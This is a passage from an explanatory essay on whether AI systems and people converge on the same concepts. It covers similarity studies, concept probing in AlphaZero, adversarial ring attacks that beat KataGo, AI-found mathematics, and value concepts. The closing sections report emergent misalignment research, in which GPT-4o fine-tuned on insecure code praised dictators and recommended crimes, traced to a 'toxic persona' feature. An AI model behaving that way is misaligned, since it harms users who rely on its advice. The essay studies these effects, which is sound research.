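| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Local and global agreement fell at almost the same rate, and the improvement with network size faded as the test became stricter. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

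The lowest figures make the disagreement look larger than it is. All three rows are consistent with lengths that differ by about a fifth on average, and a test that gives almost no credit for a 10 per cent difference would also fail many pairs of people. The fading trend is stronger evidence than these figures that distances do not converge, because agreement on distances improved little as networks got larger.

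### The reply in October

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the earlier studies disagreed partly because their tests differed in strength. They found that about 88 per cent of the tree links that vision and language networks shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour. In the five-item example, both shared links join nearest neighbours, while the link between the animals and the vehicles differs between the networks. Agreement on the tree therefore adds little evidence of global agreement.

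They also found a problem with Gröger and colleagues' correction. CKA's chance level differs from layer to layer, and the correction adjusts a network's best score using the highest chance level, even if that comes from a different layer. Suppose a small network's best score is 0.30 and its highest chance level is 0.05. Its calibrated score is 0.25/0.95, or 0.26. A larger network's best score is 0.40, but another of its layers has a chance level of 0.25. Its calibrated score is 0.15/0.75, or 0.20, so the larger network now seems less similar. If the layer with the best score has a chance level of only 0.10, correcting that layer alone would give 0.30/0.90, or 0.33, and the larger network would still score higher.

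Something similar happened with LLaMA-1, a family of language models from 2023, where calibration turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues instead chose a layer in advance, either in the middle of the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. Their result removes the main evidence against global convergence but does not show that the convergence is strong.

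Another dispute concerned the number of items. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement between vision and language networks collapses on much larger collections, such as a million pictures, if the number of neighbours stays at ten. In a collection of a thousand pictures, the closest match to a red bus may be another bus. A million pictures may include hundreds of red buses, and the ten closest could depend on the camera angle in one network and on the wording of the caption in the other. The score stays nearly stable when the number of neighbours grows with the collection, which suggests that vision and language networks share broad groupings more than fine ones.

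Shi and colleagues also show why exact distances might never agree. Suppose a network's last step multiplies two values by two weights and adds the results. If training doubles the first value and halves its weight, the output stays the same but the distances between inputs change. They prove that in a simple type of network, two training runs with different random starts can therefore end with different distances, however much data they receive. A standard penalty on large weights removes this freedom. In a second simple model, two training methods produce distances in the same order but of different sizes. At one setting, squared distances of 1 and 2 in one network are about 1.26 and 1.73 in the other.

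Some of the predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet the proofs' assumptions, so these results explain how distances can differ but not how they differ in practice. Such differences would not greatly hinder translation, because a single rule would convert one network's distances into the other's, and both networks would still sort things into the same groups.

### Molecules and simulated worlds

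Scientific models allow a test of convergence on data with less everyday human content than photographs and captions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of letters, some as a diagram of atoms and bonds, and some as the positions of its atoms in three-dimensional space.

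The models represented small molecules in very similar ways even when trained on different datasets. Among models that predict the forces between atoms, the better ones had more similar representations. We would expect this if physics determines what makes a good description of a molecule, and it fits Yudkowsky's expectation that minds will overlap on concepts for predicting the natural world.

However, on structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models gave similar representations that contained little information. These were similar mainly because they all left out the same details. Together with Usama and Chang's result on hard problems, this shows that a similarity score can be high because networks fail in the same way.

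Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also tested for convergence among several world models in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained the models in five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and a pile of small particles. Each model had a fixed vision network that turned each image into numbers and a predictor that learned how those numbers would change. The vision networks differed, but all the predictors had the same design.

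Li and colleagues measured similarity at three points to find out whether the predictors' similarity came only from the vision networks. The vision networks were already somewhat similar to one another. After one round of training, the predictors were usually less similar to one another than the vision networks had been. By the tenth round, the predictors had often become more similar to one another again, although they had not generally become more like their own vision networks. Learning to predict the same environment therefore seems to have produced some similarity that did not come from the vision networks.

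This happened mainly when the vision networks were transformers. A predictor attached to a ResNet, which uses an older design, remained the least similar in every environment. Its poor performance does not fully explain this. In the maze, it reached its goal 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three of the four predictors with DINOv2, the family of transformers used as the standard of comparison, even though its representation was much less like theirs.

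Li and colleagues also tested whether the predictors could use each other's representations by stitching them together, which meant joining the early layers of one to the later layers of another and training only a small adapter between them. Several combined models could still plan actions with limited loss of performance. Stitching is close to translation in the sense used earlier, and tests it better than a similarity score does. But success shows only that an adapter can be learned when both predictors model the same simple environment. Stitching two world models with different designs and different environments would be a harder test.

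### Brains and people

If networks converge on the structure of the world, brains should have converged on it too. Neuroscientists test this by showing hundreds or thousands of pictures to a person in a brain scanner and giving the same pictures to a network. They then check whether pictures that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network, or try to predict the brain's activity from the network's.

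Huh and colleagues review earlier studies that found substantial similarities between brains and networks, and suggest that these arise because both face the same problem of extracting structure from images and sounds. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) builds on this idea to predict that, if brains share the representation that networks are approaching, the factors that make networks more alike, such as size and ability, should also make them more like brains. Shen and colleagues' comparison of networks with brain scans belongs to the same line of research.

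This evidence has limits. Gröger and colleagues note that high-dimensional comparisons with brain recordings can inflate scores, and that the choice of measure can change which network looks most like a brain. One study that Huh and colleagues review found that training data has a large effect on how closely a network matches the brain, which weighs against the idea that any sufficiently good network will resemble one. Feather and colleagues' metamers showed that a network can rank high on a brain benchmark without having human-like vision.

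*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler et al., 2025) compared how people and vision networks judge which of several pictures are alike. People organise things at several levels. They can distinguish two breeds of dog, group dogs together, and recognise that a dog and a fish are both animals. The networks were good at judging similarities within small groups, such as breeds of dog, but much worse at judging how distant groups are related.

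This agrees with Gröger and colleagues' result that similarity is mostly local, and suggests that the gap lies in the broad categories. People can group a dog with a fish, despite their different appearance, because both are alive and move by themselves. A network that learns from still pictures has less basis for grouping them. Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained a network to imitate human judgements and used it to adjust several existing vision networks, whose judgements became more human-like at several levels of abstraction. The networks could therefore learn broad categories that ordinary training had not taught them.

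Human senses also provide an example of convergence. In 1688, William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. Huh and colleagues cite a study in which children who gained sight after being blind from birth quickly learned to do this. They infer that touch and vision lead to compatible representations, with some experience needed to connect them. But the children had human brains, so the result may depend on evolved abilities.

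### Shared data and shared design

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that they rarely vary training data, architecture and other factors that could produce agreement even if the structure of the world did not. Most large language models learn from overlapping sets of web pages, and most use some version of the transformer. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and prefer designs that run well on existing chips. Both preferences would make networks more alike even if other kinds of intelligence were possible.

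Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so models disagree about a tenth as much on a word that is 100 times as common. The error in a statistical estimate of a fixed quantity shrinks in the same way as data is added. This suggests that two models with enough data would agree closely, but they could be estimating how people use a word rather than the thing it refers to. Usage matches the thing closely for a word such as "tree", but less closely for words that people commonly use to describe things they misunderstand.

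Philosophers have also questioned the claim that representations converge on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks have similar representations but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated. It argues that representations cannot be converging on a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations, and that researchers need to study how a network uses a representation in a task before deciding what that representation stands for.

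Two networks can contain the same information without using it for the same purpose, or at all. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to judge from one model's activity whether its answers were correct. When applied to another model, the classifier was right 66 per cent of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time, so the models shared only a little of this information. When Usama and Chang removed it from a model's activity, at most 5.5 per cent of the answers changed on average. They looked only for information that a linear classifier could find, so the models may have relied on it in another form.

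Average similarity scores can also hide disagreement on the cases that matter most for safety. If two networks are tested on 1,000 items and disagree only about which items are most similar to a phone mast that looks like a pine, the disagreement lowers the score by only 0.001. If the test includes no such mast, the score does not change. Similarity scores are therefore evidence about whether networks agree on ordinary cases, not adversarial ones.

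In a better experiment, researchers would train networks of unrelated designs on data that do not overlap, including data from scales people cannot perceive and senses they lack. The models of matter partly meet these conditions, but people chose the molecules and wrote the physical theories behind much of the training data. No current system has learned mainly from records that people did not choose or from instruments that they did not design.

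The evidence that agreement rises with ability also covers a limited range of models. The 204 pairs in the studies by Gröger and You used language models from families released in 2022 and 2023, which are far weaker than the best systems of 2026. Agreement between vision and language rose as those models approached human performance on ordinary text. It could keep rising in systems that surpass people, or level off once a network has learned most of what pictures and captions have in common, because anything it learns after that would be missing from the captions.

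## What systems beyond human skill show in chess, Go and mathematics

Programs have played chess and Go better than any person for years, so researchers can use these games to study what happens to concepts in systems that have passed human level. Programs can also learn the games with much less human influence on their training data. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. Its neural network estimates who will win from a position and which moves are worth considering, and a search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations.

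### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players use. They wrote each concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. For example, one function gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while another measures how freely the pieces can move. McGrath and colleagues took many of the functions from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for evaluating positions, and added 116 of their own.

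To look for a concept, they trained a probe. Each of the network's 20 main layers turns a position into 16,384 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights to bring the sum as close as possible to the concept's value. A penalty keeps most of the weights at zero, so the probe can't do much of the work itself. McGrath and colleagues then scored the probe on new positions:

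r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Suppose four positions have mobility scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, and the squared differences between the actual scores and their average add up to 5, so r² is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. A probe that always predicted the average would have an r² of 0. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw description of the board for comparison.

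They could read many concepts more accurately from inside the network than from the board. By 64,000 training steps, the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer. The network also contained information about whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Concepts emerged in roughly this order over a million steps of training:

| Training steps | What changed |
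|---|---|
| about 16,000 | the value of the pieces began to affect AlphaZero's evaluation |
| about 32,000 | many concepts became easier to read, and king safety, mobility and threats began to predict the evaluation |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | AlphaZero adopted standard openings |
| about 128,000 | the relative values of the pieces approached those that chess players commonly use |

This is better evidence of convergence than similarity between two language models, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy. The network's design alone can't explain it either, since the probe for Stockfish's evaluation did very badly early in training. However, AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules and a separate grid for each kind of piece, so it didn't have to learn what a bishop was.

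Probes did badly on some concepts, especially those about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The network may not represent these concepts, or the probe may need more weights than the penalty allows, because a position usually has more pawns than other pieces. For some other concepts, such as threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then dropped. The network may use this information for a later calculation and then discard it, or it may store it in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

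Some of the largest errors came in 12 positions where White could capture Black's queen and the probe rated White's chances far above Stockfish's rating. Stockfish's evaluation rules can ignore an unfinished exchange of pieces because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to do some of the looking ahead. The two programs evaluate the same position differently because they don't divide the work between evaluation and search in the same way.

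A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the concept, and its success doesn't show that the network uses what the probe detected. McGrath and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by predicting AlphaZero's evaluations from human concepts, but this too shows only a correlation.

Separate training runs were more alike in their concepts than in their moves. Concepts developed in much the same way in a second run. But when McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on a standard opening, the Ruy Lopez, two strongly preferred one reply for Black and two preferred another. In chess theory, there is little difference between these replies. This fits Kulveit's expectation that learners end up with similar solutions when there are few good ones and can differ when there are several.

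### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people did not have. They first compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. In a late layer of the network, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human ones. The raw descriptions of the two sets varied about equally, so AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that the human games lacked.

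To find out what it was, they collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with weaker ones that its search had rejected. They then looked for a list of weights, v, with

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen continuation, z⁻ is its activity along a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. They kept the weights as small as possible in total. The result is a candidate for whatever made AlphaZero prefer the chosen plan. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

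Schut and colleagues then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate concept. They used a version that chose the final version's move in less than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and checked whether it improved on the others more than it would have after training on random positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games, which left fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

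Four grandmasters took part in the next stage: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores don't identify the players:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
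|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In total, the players answered 13 of 52 puzzles correctly before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. No comparison group studied unrelated positions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier, so the evidence that the players learned the concepts is encouraging but limited.

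One of the concepts combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one example, White moves a bishop to a square where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to a square it could have reached in the first place. This apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which leaves Black's king less well protected. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and get the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

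Chess players already knew about provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens. According to Schut and colleagues, the new element was a plan that made a slow, strategic queen sacrifice possible. Inside AlphaZero's network, they found links between this concept and the familiar ones of gaining space and recapturing pieces. Such concepts seem to be new combinations of old ones, which AlphaZero applies even where they go against human principles. This fits Shah's forecast that systems will reach human concepts first and then go beyond them.

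The method kept only concepts that another network could learn, so the result doesn't show that all of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught. Some of the discarded 97.6 per cent may have applied to only a single position, so we can't treat that whole group as alien concepts. The network being taught was also an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same design, which makes its success weak evidence about what people can learn. The grandmasters provide separate evidence on that point, but they saw only four examples of each concept. They would not have learned an idea that takes thousands of examples to grasp, even if it was very useful to AlphaZero.

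Some of AlphaZero's choices may be hard to teach because its limits differ from a person's. A grandmaster with a winning position often simplifies it to reduce the chance of a mistake. Chess players call such moves safer, but which moves are safer depends on the mistakes a player is likely to make. AlphaZero got no extra reward in training for quick or simple wins, so it sometimes chooses a slow win through positions that a tired person would avoid.

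### Circular groups in Go

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. Players call a group alive if the opponent cannot capture it. The rules determine whether a group can survive correct play, so the concept of a living group doesn't depend on human psychology.

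KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, also learned by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a large ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but usually keeps predicting a win with more than 99 per cent confidence, often until one move before it loses them.

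KataGo plays better when its search examines more positions before each move, but the attacker still won most of the games:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions. The attacker is otherwise a poor player. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, a novice on the research team beat the attacker convincingly.

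People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that these rings rarely occur in human games but that an attacker can create them reliably. Other strong Go programs have the same weakness.

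KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker had stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the repaired program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this repair and two others. One was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. In each case they trained a new attacker, and the defender examined 65,536 positions per move:

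| Repair | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three attackers still used rings. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but people found them about equally easy to handle. Attacks needed more resources after the repairs, but the weakness remained. The tests don't cover later versions of KataGo, although *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks as ways to exploit KataGo.

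### Whether KataGo has the concept of a living group

KataGo may lack a concept that people have. Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs fail to represent circular shapes, which amateurs learn easily. A beginner who knows the capture rule can apply it to a ring of any size. A program that learns to defend one kind of ring and then loses to another seems to have memorised examples instead.

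The other interpretation is that KataGo has the concept of a living group but computes it by a method that fails on large rings. It could hardly beat professionals if it misjudged most groups. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's developer suggested the network learned a local rule that combines information from neighbouring points. A group is normally alive if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. A local rule might count eyes by passing a running total from stone to stone. On a ring, that total could travel all the way round and return, so that the network counts the same eye twice.

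A comment under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* explains why training might not remove such a flaw. Small rings are common, and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them. Large rings whose survival is in doubt probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. A rule that handled them correctly would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, but would add almost no wins in ordinary play.

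Wang and colleagues found some evidence for a localised flaw when they compared two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed a ring or left it open. The network's activity was similar in layer 25 but differed clearly in a few parts of layer 26. The repair training changed the same parts in a similar way.

The transformer's losses make it harder to blame the weakness on network designs that process the board in small neighbourhoods. But a transformer could still learn a local rule if relying on one rarely lost it games during training. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, in which the program plays only opponents with the same blind spot.

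The evidence fits a flawed method better than a missing concept. In either case, KataGo and people agree on ordinary groups and disagree on unusual ones, just as image classifiers and people agree on ordinary images and disagree on adversarial examples. In one respect, the Go result is stronger evidence against the view that ability brings agreement, because the rules fix the correct answer and KataGo had far more practice than any person. David Wu, who developed KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

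A defender of natural abstractions can reply that KataGo rarely had to deal with large rings, and that it improved when it did. More search also helped, because following a line of play to the end reveals which stones survive. But examining about 2,400 times as many positions only reduced the attacker's success rate from 97.3 to 72 per cent. Greater ability therefore moved KataGo towards the right answer slowly, and that much search would be impractical in most games.

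### New mathematics from language models

Language models handle a much wider range of tasks than game programs, but they learned from human writing, so familiar concepts in their work are weaker evidence that humans and AI converge on the same abstractions. Mathematics is still a useful test because a model can solve problems that people have failed to solve, and experts can examine how it did so.

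In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described ten results as solving long-standing problems or making substantial progress on them. The fields include high-dimensional geometry, group theory and combinatorics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Because the problems were already open in established fields, their statements use concepts that mathematicians know, but the proofs could still contain new concepts.

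OpenAI had announced another result in May, a disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form three such pairs, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four points can form five. The question is easy to understand, but answering it for large numbers of points takes advanced mathematics. According to OpenAI, the disproof has already inspired further work. If so, mathematicians could follow the argument well enough to build on it, much as the grandmasters could use some of AlphaZero's ideas.

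The way OpenAI produced the August manuscripts limits what we can learn from them about the model's own concepts. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI explains that a model found the arguments and people then worked with the same model to turn them into manuscripts. People writing for other mathematicians have good reason to replace a strange idea with a familiar one where they can. As in the chess study, an idea nobody could explain would probably not reach the reader.

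The model also wrote formal versions of its proofs. A formal proof spells out each step so that a simple program can check it, and it builds every new definition from earlier ones. A reader can therefore, in principle, trace an unfamiliar concept back to familiar ones, but the chain of definitions might be too long for anyone to follow. Formal checking also can't show whether a new definition is useful beyond that proof, as a good abstraction would be.

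Proofs without a formal version are harder to check. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Novelty is also hard to judge. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an OpenAI vice-president had claimed that GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found solutions already in print. A concept that looks new to one mathematician could likewise come from an obscure paper in the model's training data.

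A better test, similar to the one with the grandmasters, would be to teach mathematicians a definition from one of the proofs and see whether it helped them solve other problems. Researchers would also need to compare the written argument with the model's internal activity, because the two can differ even in simple arithmetic, as they did when Claude described how it added 36 and 59. If a concept helped a model find a proof but the model could not put it into words, the concept would not appear in the manuscript.

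## Whether agreement extends to values and other mind-dependent concepts

People and a superintelligence could agree about objects, numbers and temperature and still disagree about consent, harm or what is good. The rules of Go determine whether a group of stones is alive, and a simple program can check whether a formal proof is valid, but there is no such check for whether a patient has consented to an operation.

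### Boundaries that lie partly in human minds

A patient who signs a 40-page form before an operation has consented only if she understood it and felt free to refuse. "Consent" therefore depends on "easy to understand", which is Yudkowsky's example of a mind-dependent concept, since the same form may be clear to her surgeon but not to her. Harm can also depend on what a person wants. A needle does the same damage to an earlobe whether or not its owner wanted an earring, but most people would call it harm only if she didn't.

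Yudkowsky expects people and AI to overlap least on mind-dependent concepts, and he counts human values among them. In his comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he added that most people can't see this dependence because they project the boundary of a concept onto the world. One participant supported him by arguing that much of what people want for its own sake consists of experiences, such as delight or freedom from pain, and that people usually also want some control over their own futures. The participant contrasted this with a robot built only to reduce the amount of blue in the universe, which would need to consider itself only if it was blue.

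Another participant doubted that this makes values special, since a biologist can describe what an animal species values by watching its behavior. Someone who met intelligent aliens could likewise learn what they value and what they find easy to understand, without imagining herself in their place. An AI could learn such a boundary by observing people, as Wentworth suggested about "easy to understand", without using it for its own purposes.

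### Why predicting people requires their values

According to a further reply to Yudkowsky, an AI that predicts anything closely involving people will have variables for what they value, because treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 products. A table of a customer's choice from every possible pair would need 499,500 entries. If her choices are consistent, 1,000 numbers are enough to predict them, one for how much she values each product. Real customers are less consistent, but even a rough model of their values is useful because it needs so many fewer numbers.

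The same reply, less confidently, extended the argument to what people would come to value after more thought. Someone who watches a young cousin grow up can often foresee what the cousin will care about later. An objector pointed out that what people say they value often differs from what they choose. The answer was that professed values also help with prediction, because people use them to understand themselves and partly act on them. Knowing the correct answer to a mathematics problem helps a teacher predict pupils' mistakes. Similarly, knowing the position someone is struggling to express makes it easier to predict what they will say next.

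The objector accepted that a superintelligence would understand all this, but doubted that people's values are coherent enough to apply far outside ordinary human life. If they aren't, an AI could learn the human concept of harm perfectly and still find no definite answer in an unfamiliar case, because the concept doesn't contain one.

Another argument in the discussion was that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with people's could not understand physics books, so it would have to repeat centuries of experiments. If it shared enough concepts to learn from the books, it could probably learn what people value as well. This is a good reason to doubt that a powerful AI would be alien in every respect, but it is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky's 2024 position, under which an AI could share the concept of an electron but not the concept of consent.

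### Knowing a concept and using it

Both sides can be right, because an AI could understand human values without sharing them. A caterer who isn't religious can learn exactly which foods are kosher and still eat pork at home. The caterer represents "kosher" as a fact about customers and uses it to predict what they will accept. An AI could represent harm in the same way. The participant who argued that an AI would have variables for human values also saw little reason to expect those variables to be related to the AI's own values in a way people would like.

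People also have moral concepts that do not govern their behaviour. A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* observed that everyone can understand complete egoism and complete altruism, though human instincts produce neither.

An AI might not reason with the human concepts it can reproduce. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's comment, participants considered an imaginary AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by predicting which marks on the paper the examiner would accept, without considering what the questions mean. One participant objected that if such a system had learned to predict philosophers' books, it would have had to extract their opinions from its simulations countless times and would be very good at it. The reply was that training can reward only agreement with opinions that somebody gave, which leaves open how the system would judge a case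 no philosopher had considered.

Some language models may hold information about human experience that they don't draw on as people do when describing an abstract idea. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments from cognitive science on 21 models. When people list the properties of an abstract idea, they often mention feelings, bodily sensations and social situations. The models' answers differed from people's by a large and consistent margin. Yet a search inside one family of models, Gemma, found internal features related to such experiences. Listing properties is different from making a decision, so the result doesn't show whether the models would ignore this information when choosing what to do.

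### Which human judgements language models match

A larger study measured what models know about the concepts behind ordinary words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the researchers compared four language models with thousands of people on about 4,442 English words. The 18 features they rated fell into three groups:

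- seven non-bodily features, including valence (how good or bad the thing is) and arousal (how exciting it is);
- six sensory features, such as how much people experience the thing by sight, touch or smell;
- five motor features, such as how much people experience it through actions of the foot and leg.

Xu and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if a model and people put the words in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table combines their figures with some from an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023):

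| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that the model agreed less well in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-bodily features, 4 of 24 on sensory features and 2 of 20 on motor features. The modest figure for arousal is partly due to disagreement among people, since GPT-4 agreed with individuals about arousal more closely than they agreed with each other.

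The models in the study did better on good and bad than on movements of the leg, which is roughly the opposite of what we might expect if agreement depended only on how far a concept was from physical structure. Much of the difference comes from what people write about. Writers constantly say how they feel about things, so the word "funeral" appears near "grief" in many stories. Few explain how they use their legs to get out of a chair, because every reader already knows. Xu and colleagues add that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does, since people who are blind from birth can learn a good deal about colour from language.

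Training on images also seems to help. GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5, learned from images as well as text, and it improved most on features closely related to sight. The strength of a feature's link to sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement, but only 26 per cent for Google's PaLM and Gemini. The companies have published little about how else the models differ, so images may not be the only cause.

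The reversal is only partial, because every question was about human experience. How much people use their legs when they encounter a ball is a fact about people, unlike the charge of an electron. The study shows that a model can learn a concept that depends on human minds if people write about it often enough.

The study provides less evidence about moral concepts. Most people would rate "surgery" as unpleasant and "revenge" as sometimes pleasant, but neither rating settles whether an act is right. The study also measured what the models knew about concepts, not how they used them. When Xu and colleagues asked the models how much they experienced things through the senses, the models answered that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience them and made the same change for the other features. A model could answer all of these questions well and still, like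 the caterer, know people's rules without following them.

### Training on insecure code

An experiment from 2025 gave some evidence that models also use a broad concept of good and bad. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model further training on a small, specialised dataset, in this case 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a wider set of 48.

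Most of the effect disappeared when the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course. The models therefore seemed to respond to the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

The fine-tuning examples contained nothing about dictators, so some part of the model must influence both how it writes code and what it says about politics. One candidate is a general variable for good and bad. If training pushed that variable towards "bad", every behaviour that depended on it would change at once. *Even Eliezer Yudkowsky says this is good news!* (Clark, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky calling the result possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He suggested that good things, even secure code, were becoming tangled together in "a central preference vector". In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from the supplement to their book,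 he and Soares call it a positive but minor update that they think matters mainly for relatively weak AIs.

### Concept or character

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI looked for the variable responsible. They first showed that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to split GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad data, and tested each by adding it to the original model's activity. Ten stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

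In ordinary text, the most powerful of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the toxic persona. Many of the others were linked to sarcasm or fiction. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Playing a bad character makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits. Some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

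Results from 2026 partly support this account. Nadaf had one model, Qwen2.5-14B, process the same answers after an introduction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the difference in the model's activity between the two was similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked this pattern during fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding the pattern to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour in the training data, so the drop to zero is weak evidence about why that behaviour spreads.

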